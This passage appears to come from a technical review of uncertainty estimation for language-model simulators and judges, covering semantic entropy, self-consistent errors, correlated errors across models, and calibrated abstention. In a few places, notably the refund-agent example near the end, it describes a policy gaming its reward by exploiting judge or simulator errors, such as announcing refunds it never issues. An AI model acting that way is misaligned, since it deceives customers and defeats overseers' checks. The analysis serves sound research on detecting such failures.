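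Semantic entropy still detects errors because a language model often spreads its probability over several answers when its training text doesn't settle the question. Most questions in these tests also have one right answer, so variation in meaning usually indicates missing knowledge. For simulated customers, though, two opposite replies can both be realistic. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that variation within one model mainly reveals ambiguity in the data, and that finding the model's own limits requires comparing it with other models.

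### Temperature and post-training

The spread among samples also depends on settings, such as temperature, that are unrelated to what the model has learned. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asked an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model 296 questions about real events, ten times at each of ten temperatures. The share of answers in the largest group fell from 66 per cent at temperature 0.2 to 30 per cent at 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37 per cent up to a temperature of about 1.6, so over most of that range the answers became much more varied without becoming less accurate. A penalty strength or halting threshold chosen at one temperature would therefore need adjusting at another.

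*Post-training*, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, may also reduce the spread. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement among the samples always correlated with correctness, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

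Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with each other most, but this agreement did not improve its accuracy. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the same GPQA questions.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of samples giving the majority answer | 82% | 89% |
| Majority answer correct | 52% | 48% |
| Cases with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
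| Majority answer wrong in those cases | 36% | 48% |

Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This fits OpenAI's earlier report that post-training made a model less well calibrated. But Ding didn't compare the same model before and after post-training, so the cause remains open. Having GPT-4.1-mini reason step by step before answering helped somewhat, reducing the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 per cent in a paired comparison.

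These results may apply more directly to judges than to simulators, because a judge often chooses from a few grades, much as the models chose from four options. If a judge passes a conversation in all ten samples, that is weak evidence that the conversation deserved to pass.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar acknowledged this weakness when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are and how well other methods detect them.

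They first took each model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer, and *inconsistent* if any differed. Even an error that appears in 14 of the 15 samples therefore counts as inconsistent.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the answer varies between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. The share of errors that repeated sampling can't detect therefore grew with model size.

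They then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first used the average probability of the words in the answer, the second asked the model whether its answer was true, and the third was semantic entropy. The fourth was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets.

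| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its poor score on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition, because all samples of such an error agree and the entropy is close to 0, while some correct answers vary a little and have higher entropy. The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition didn't require it. Even the model's internal activations distinguished correct answers less clearly from self-consistent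 errors than from inconsistent ones.

This weakness is more serious when training a policy than in question answering. Suppose a simulator makes 100 errors that favour the refund agent, 70 of them inconsistent and 30 self-consistent. A semantic-entropy penalty might remove the reward from most of the 70, so an agent that issued commands at random would encounter far fewer errors that reward it. But a policy that learns from its rewards needs to find only one of the 30 self-consistent errors, which it can then repeat in every conversation.

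### Checking with a second model

Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or given the same wrong answer less consistently. Llama was five times as large, so it could probably answer some questions that Qwen couldn't. This comparison doesn't show how much errors overlap between models of similar ability.

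Tan and colleagues used this difference by giving the first model's answer to a second model and training another probe on the second model's activations. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × first probe's score + λ × second probe's score,

with λ chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, adding the second probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they didn't. The second model only has to read the answer once, so the check is much cheaper than drawing ten more samples.

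The score depended on the choice of second model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the first probe alone scored 0.825. Using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the second model raised the score to 0.836, a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's activations.

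Unlike repeated sampling, the probes need labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The shop could get them by holding back some of its logs and comparing the simulator's predictions with what happened. But the logs contain no refunds without an order number, so the probes would have to generalise to those cases, which matter most.

### Evidence from other world models

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, compared seventeen uncertainty signals on four world models, which predict the consequences of actions in mazes, games and simulated robots, mostly from images. These are not language models, but the results are relevant because many of the signals are computed from the spread of the model's predictions, as semantic entropy is.

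In one test, the researchers opened a maze door that had stayed sealed during training. An uncertainty signal should be higher in the room behind that door than in familiar parts of the maze. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two areas apart, with one column for each world model.

| Signal | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
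| Self-ensemble, three passes | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Lucid World Model | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

A score below 0.5 means the signal rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. According to Wen and colleagues, the new room's walls looked like those seen in training, so the models made sharp predictions about it. In a second test, they replaced the actions in simulated rollouts with random ones. Entropy rose by at most 14 per cent in DreamerV3 but more than doubled on three of four tasks in OC-STORM. Prediction-based signals can therefore work, but developers can't assume they will.

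Wen and colleagues' own method, the Lucid World Model, trains the simulator to record how much evidence supports each prediction. The prediction's uncertainty is 2/(2 + S), where S is the total evidence. Two situations can produce the same prediction with very different uncertainty, such as 0.01 when S is 198 and 0.5 when S is 2. Training pushes S towards zero unless observed transitions support the prediction. The method requires retraining the simulator, so developers couldn't add it to a commercial language model that they only prompt.

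Wen and colleagues also discarded the fifth of simulated steps with the highest uncertainty and measured how much the average error fell. Ranking steps by their depth in the rollout alone worked as well as ranking them by entropy or by their own method. When they compared only steps at the same depth, which Kim and Sreenath did not do, discarding steps by entropy removed almost none of the error on two of three tasks, while their method removed up to 23 per cent.

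No signal computed from the simulator's input can reflect a change that the input doesn't contain. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing experiment, an unexpected shove raised the error more than elevenfold. Ensemble disagreement didn't change, because the shove had not yet appeared in the images the predictors received.

### When the spread is informative

Two planning methods make good use of sampled outcomes, but in both the variation reflects something real about the task. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains an image-based model, again not a language model, to generate several possible futures. Its planner draws ten futures for each plan and treats them as an ensemble. It favours plans whose futures end near the goal, and adds a bonus for variation among them.

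The bonus helps a robot look for things it can't see. In a simulated kitchen where the robot had to reach a fridge, the bonus raised successes from one in six attempts to five in six when less than half of the fridge was visible at the start. When the fridge was in full view, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since the sampled futures vary when the robot doesn't know where the fridge is, and it can find out by looking around. Feng and colleagues used the variation to guide exploration and did not test whether it identified the model's mistakes.

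*PlanU*, by Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), uses language models. It searches a tree of possible actions and stores a distribution of returns for each action. In a simple example, one stock always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 60 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. An earlier search method keeps only the most frequent outcome, so it values the second stock at 1 and buys it. PlanU averages the outcomes, so it values the second stock at 0.6 and buys the first.

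Deng and colleagues then tested PlanU on block-stacking tasks in which each action failed 20 per cent of the time. With Mistral-7B, it solved 80 per cent of the four-step tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the earlier method. The lead was smaller with some other models, and with one of them the two methods tied on the eight-step tasks. PlanU also merges states whose descriptions have similar embeddings, so rewording alone doesn't make a state look new.

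PlanU's returns come from trying actions in the task environment, so their spread measures how unreliable the actions are, not just a simulator's own probabilities. PlanU doesn't penalise uncertainty and, by default, optimistically adds a bonus for unfamiliar states to the average return.

### From answering questions to predicting next states

No published work seems to measure how well sample disagreement detects a language model's errors in predicting the next state. The evidence above on language models comes mainly from questions with known answers. The closest test on next states, in *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a model's own probabilities instead of samples. *MLE-World* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 500,000 recorded runs of machine-learning programs. Given a program and a description of its data, the model predicts what the terminal would show,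 including error messages and scores.

The first token of each prediction gives the outcome, either a clean run or one of 81 kinds of failure. Ko and colleagues use the probability of the most likely outcome as a confidence score. They sorted 1,700 held-out programs into five groups by this score, and the predicted outcome, terminal output and validation score all matched the real results more often in the higher-confidence groups. Overall, the model predicted the right outcome for 86.4 per cent of programs and the right terminal output for 77.9 per cent.

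This is indirect evidence that sample disagreement could work. If the developers sampled that first token many times at temperature 1, the share of samples that match the most likely outcome would approach the same probability. Reading the probability directly takes only one call, and there are no samples to group. The refund simulator could likewise begin each reply with a field such as "approved", "refused" or "error", so that measuring its uncertainty about the outcome would take almost no extra computation.

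However, the held-out programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar states. On three tasks left out of training, only 53.3 per cent of terminal outputs were correct. A confidence score would protect a policy on such tasks only if the score fell along with accuracy.

Disagreement could also be less reliable for next-state prediction than for question answering, because a customer's reply can vary for good reasons. The customer-service model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* considers several plausible replies before predicting one. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that there is no simple way to estimate the uncertainty of what users and tools send back. It found large differences between the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to simulated customers' messages and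 those assigned by the model that wrote them. The agent's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how unusual a customer's message is.

Disagreement is also harder to measure in long outputs. Two simulated web pages may list different products without either being wrong, so comparing whole pages would exaggerate the uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies, so they split each one into claims, generated questions about each claim and sampled three new answers per question. The method detected false claims better than asking the model to check them, but using it on simulated web pages would require many more model calls at every step.

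In a rollout, an early guess can also make later samples agree. Ten samples might give ten different delivery dates for the kettle, and the rollout continues from one of them, such as twelve days ago. At the next step, all ten samples approve the refund because the invented date is now part of the input. A penalty applied only at that step would be zero, even though the approval depends on a guess. Developers could carry the earlier uncertainty forward, as the Lucid World Model does by multiplying the trust values of successive steps, or sample whole rollouts from the point where the date is still unknown.

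## Do different models disagree where one of them is wrong?

When a simulator repeats an error in every sample, a second language model can give a different answer. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen did. In larger studies, different models also disagree on many of each other's errors, but they share far more errors than chance would produce, and the most accurate models tend to share the most.

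### The rate of false agreement

*False agreement* happens when two models accept the same false claim, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Suppose two judges check finished refund conversations, and each wrongly passes 10 per cent of those that broke the shop's rules. If their errors were independent, both judges would pass only 1 per cent of the rule-breaking conversations. In practice the share is usually larger, because a conversation that misleads one judge is likely to mislead the other.

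Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. The rest is ρ times the standard deviations of the two models' errors. The table applies the formula to the two judges.

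| Correlation ρ | Both judges accept the false claim | Share of one judge's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families and from the same family, respectively. Using a second judge from a different family therefore reduces false agreement by about one percentage point in this example. Using a more accurate second judge can reduce it by more. If that judge comes from the same family (ρ = 0.36) but accepts only 5 per cent of false claims, false agreement falls to 2.9 per cent.

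### Shared errors in 15 open models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical entailment and film reviews. They obtained each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from probes on its internal activations.

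The probes shared fewer errors than the models' outputs did, mainly because the probes were more accurate. Two models both accepted a false claim in 13.3 per cent of cases when judged by their outputs, and in 9.1 per cent when judged by one type of probe. Because the outputs were biased towards "yes", the comparison used a threshold at which outputs and probes accepted equally many claims. The overlap expected by chance, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent.

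Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40 per cent of the more accurate probe's errors. This result is worse than those in the table above because the probes made more errors than the imaginary judges. Two probes that each accept about 23 per cent of false claims would both accept about 5.4 per cent of them by chance.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but had little effect on false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement changed little partly because two of the families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could only appear in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs did about one point better with one type of probe and no better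 with the other.

The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs of models. Developers therefore learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models come from different companies. Even such a test may underestimate false agreement, because the claims here came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written.

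### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without labels by using pairs of claims where exactly one is true. For the refund agent, a pair could be "the customer asked within the refund period" and "the customer asked after the refund period ended". A judge that accepts both claims is wrong about the false one, so two judges that do this share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false.

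The rate of these double contradictions is a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose two judges read 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where both judges reject the true claim, because accepting one claim and rejecting the other looks like a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the verdicts alone can find these errors, because swapping the claims' "true" and "false" labels would leave every verdict unchanged.

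With the bias towards "yes" removed, the check found between 30 and 78 per cent of false agreements among outputs, depending on the dataset, and between 5 and 77 per cent among probes. The check is least useful when judges make consistent mistakes. For example, if two judges both assume a 30-day refund period when the shop allows only 14 days, both would accept the claim that day 20 is "within the refund period" and reject the opposite claim, so neither would contradict itself.

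The researchers also trained classifiers to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Their AUROC averaged 0.82 on the kind of data they were trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. When a classifier trained on other datasets ranked claims about common misconceptions, 40 per cent of those it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 36 per cent of claims picked at random. Ranking claims by how close the less confident probe was to its decision threshold worked better on new data, with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to fit the probes.

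### Models that are wrong in the same way

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer. When there are more possible answers, two wrong models can give different ones, so disagreement can still reveal an error.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

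When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74 per cent of their joint errors there, 13 points more than two average models. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all of them.

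If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2 per cent. The table shows how this overlap affects detection by combining that figure with the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured. It holds the correlation fixed, though in reality the correlation would vary with the task.

| Type of question | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Shared errors that raise no alarm | Share of one model's errors that disagreement exposes |
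|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 4.2% | 58% |
| Four options | 60% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Mostly ten options | 42% | 1.8% | 82% |

Ding found a similar overlap between models from different companies in a small test with 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50 to 71 per cent of cases. The models' preferences for certain answer positions would alone produce a match in only 27 to 38 per cent. On competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, GPT models' confident errors were often scattered across different numbers.

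Shared errors also make a judge too generous. In the leaderboard data, each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. If the refund agent and its judge come from the same developer, the judge's errors may tend to favour the agent. Errors of this kind did the most damage in the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues.

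### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If n judges' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 9 judges, n_eff is 9 votes if ρ = 0, about 3.5 if ρ = 0.2, and 1 if ρ = 1. Adding judges can't raise n_eff above 1/ρ.

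*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula, taking ρ as the average correlation between two judges' errors. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. A second calculation, which doesn't assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16.

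Changing the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Some of the overlap reflects ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Even on items where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, though, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

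In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, nine samples from one model are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, while nine different models with the lower correlation would be equivalent to 2.1. When each vote used three answers, voting among different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than voting among samples from the best model. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

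Developers can't work out how often the whole panel fails from the effective number of votes. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. All three could still be wrong together in none of the cases, an eighth or a quarter, depending on how the errors overlap. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. The factor by which it underestimated joint failure grew with the number of models, so developers need to measure joint failure directly.

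### Majority votes and alarms

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent, while the majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the weak majority vote to correlated errors, but that is only part of the explanation. The panel also included models with accuracies as low as 57.7 per cent, and several weak models can outvote a strong one. Correlation still had a large effect, since 15 independent voters with the models' average accuracy of about 75 per cent would reach a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time.

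Some of the shared errors came from missing information. The hardest questions included two about a resolution that the prompt didn't contain and one about a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. A language-model simulator also lacks information it needs if the shop changes its refund rule and nobody adds the new rule to the prompt.

An uncertainty signal requires some disagreement when the answer is wrong, but it doesn't require the majority to be right. Both panels did well by that standard, but with a drawback. The table counts any disagreement as a warning. The figures for the legal panel are calculated from the numbers of questions that all, some or none of the models answered correctly.

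| | Kohli, nine judges | Manrique and colleagues, 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 71.8% | 90.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Questions that raise an alarm | 68% | At least 67% |
| Errors caught | 90% of the majority's | At least 83% of the best model's |
| Alarms that point to such an error | 37% | 12–14% |

In the legal test, roughly seven out of eight alarms would be on questions that the best model had answered correctly. A rule that halted rollouts on this alarm would end most of them within a few steps. Requiring several models to dissent would produce fewer alarms but miss more errors. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

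### A judge with a different design

Judges that work in different ways might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a text and a list of grading criteria and returns a probability for each permitted grade, without writing any reasoning. All five judges graded the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, which humans had also graded.

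The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts and checked the three language models' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0 per cent repeated Jev's wrong grade, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

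The human grades are imperfect. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters had disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, such as how readily to award the top grade. If so, all the judges lacked the same information, which would help explain why their errors overlap. The overlap is still harmful, because a policy trained on these judges would learn to get high grades from them rather than from the human raters.

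The overlap in errors also limited the gain from combining judges. In one setup, a decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed uncertain ones to a language model. This often saved more than half the cost, but with the cheaper language models it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data. The gain was small because the language model could correct only the verdicts it received, and it would have repeated most of the confident errors anyway.

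### Evidence that a second model helps

Cross-model checks look better when compared with drawing more samples from one model. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best result that sample disagreement could give by training a neural network to predict, from the similarities among ten sampled answers, whether the model's main answer was wrong. Existing methods, including semantic entropy, performed almost as well as that network, so a better formula for the same samples would add little.

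They then drew ten answers from a second model and measured how often these agreed in meaning with the first ten. The combined score was

(1 − λ) × disagreement within the model + λ × disagreement between the models.

Across three sets of factual questions, using Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Adding answers from the weaker and much smaller Llama-2-13B also improved detection when Llama-3-70B was the model under test, provided λ was not too high. Even a weak model correctly answers some questions that a strong one gets wrong, but relying on it too much introduces its errors.

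Generating ten more answers with a large model takes a lot of compute, so Xue and colleagues also tested a version that calls the second model only when the samples show moderate disagreement. It kept 95 per cent of the improvement while calling the second model on 72 to 87 per cent of questions. However, it misses self-consistent errors because it accepts answers without a check when the samples agree strongly. That may be reasonable for question answering, but it would be a poor choice for training a policy.

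Other work supports using a second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the answer once, without writing one of its own, and uses the result to score how likely the answer is to be right. On general knowledge, reading and arithmetic questions, this worked better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty that took about as much computation. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a wrong translation had passed as correct until a second model, tried to save money, produced a different one. The paper concludes that disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

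### Reconciling the two sets of results

These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Xue and colleagues compared a second model against more samples from the first, while Kohli and Manrique compared a panel against independent voters or the best single model. An error correlation of about 0.4 is much lower than 0.8 but still far from zero.

The number of possible wrong answers matters too. Xue and colleagues asked for names, dates and other short facts, so two models that don't know the answer will often invent different ones. Kohli's judges had only three labels to choose from. Open questions can also produce more joint failures, but those failures are more likely to be visible as disagreement. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model was nearly always right, partly because some would guess correctly.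 Without the options, no model answered 10 of the questions correctly.

The number of options is an imperfect guide to whether models will disagree, because wrong answers are rarely equally likely. The Colombian questions had three wrong options each, yet the models mostly chose the same one. Similarly, two simulated refund systems could both apply the usual 30-day limit even with thousands of possible replies.

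A stronger model knows more and so exposes more of a weaker model's errors, but two strong models are more likely to share the errors they still make. How strong the second model needs to be also depends on the task. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a different model of the same size was enough on multiple-choice knowledge questions, while a stronger one helped more on open trivia questions. If the second model is much stronger, developers should also consider using it as the simulator or judge instead. That would take more computation per step, but checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one already adds ten times the original computation.

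For the refund agent, this suggests that a second model would be most useful for invented details, such as the delivery date, and least useful for the judge's final pass-or-fail verdict, even though that verdict determines the reward.

### What shared pretraining does to an ensemble

The members of a classical ensemble learn only from the recordings. They differ because they start from different random weights, as in MOReL, or because each is trained on a random resample of the recordings, in which some examples appear more than once and others not at all.

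Language models also share much of their pretraining text. Their disagreement can still reveal topics on which that text is sparse or contradictory, but it can't reveal their mistake when the text clearly states a rule that doesn't apply to this shop.

Resampling the data used in the last stage of training does little to make errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues refitted the probes in each pair on separate halves of the labelled claims. The error correlation fell by only 0.043 for one type of probe and not at all for the other, and false agreement did not change. So the overlap must have come mainly from the underlying models or the claims. Giving five copies of one model different portions of the shop's logs would probably have a similarly small effect.

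Models from different companies also differ in architecture, size and post-training, while models that differ only in their random starts do not. This probably helps explain why their errors are less correlated than those of repeated samples. But some developers train on other companies' outputs, which removes part of the difference. For example, the Decider's training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and a closely related OpenAI model was one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors.

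None of these studies proves that shared pretraining text causes the overlap. Models could also fail together because a question is hard, an essential document is missing or the answer key is wrong. A direct test would be to train language models on separate bodies of text and compare their errors.

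## When should a simulator or judge abstain, and what should happen then?

An uncertainty score becomes useful once developers decide how much uncertainty is too much. *Calibrated abstention* means declining to answer below a confidence threshold set on labelled cases, so that the answers given meet a target error rate. For judges, that error rate can be mathematically guaranteed, but training a policy breaks the main condition for the guarantee. Developers also have to decide what follows an abstention, because a policy will learn to cause abstentions if they bring more reward than its usual results.

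### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for judges that pick the better of two answers. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence c is at least λ. Given a target error rate α and a small probability δ, the method looks for a λ such that

P(verdict differs from the human verdict | c ≥ λ) ≤ α.

The threshold it picks satisfies this with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the labelled set.

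The same steps work for a pass-or-fail judge. Suppose the shop's staff label 500 finished refund conversations, and the developers choose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

1. Run the judge on every labelled conversation and record its verdict and confidence.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the verdicts it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ.
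4. If the limit is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the observed error is below the target, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. The developers therefore keep 0.90, and the judge decides about 40 per cent of conversations. Because they test the thresholds in order, they don't need to correct δ for trying several. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it tests, which happens with probability at most δ.

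Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers to real users' requests, with a target of 85 per cent agreement with people. They used 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 labelled cases. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time when it judged everything. Accepting its verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.85 met the target in only 0.1 per cent of splits. Choosing the threshold by observed error, without the upper limit, met it in 54 per cent. The full method, which used GPT-4 and two cheaper judges, met it in 91 per cent of splits, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90 per cent when δ = 0.1. It decided 63 per cent of the cases.

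The guarantee doesn't require a good confidence score, but with a poor one the judge has to abstain on most cases. Judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with example verdicts from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Random example verdicts reduced it to 0.113, so most of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

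### Why training breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It also limits only the average error across accepted cases. With a target of 10 per cent, the judge could misjudge every instance of a behaviour that makes up 5 per cent of accepted cases and still meet the target.

Suppose the refund agent sometimes announces a refund without issuing it, and the judge confidently passes every such conversation. They make up 5 per cent of accepted conversations, and the judge is wrong on 2 per cent of the rest. Its overall error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9 per cent, which meets the target. The false announcements earn full reward, so training makes them more frequent. Once they make up half of the accepted conversations, the error is 51 per cent, even though the judge and the threshold haven't changed.

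Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by taking the labelled cases from one group of chatbots and the test cases from another. The method still met its target in more than 90 per cent of splits, at every target they tried. But nobody had trained the new chatbots to score well with this judge, so their answers were not especially likely to be the kind it judged poorly.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured what happens when training does push in that direction. Their policy proposes changes to how small language models are trained. The simulator, GPT-6 Sol, reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help, and this prediction determines the reward. To check the simulator, they ran proposals as real experiments on tasks outside the training set.

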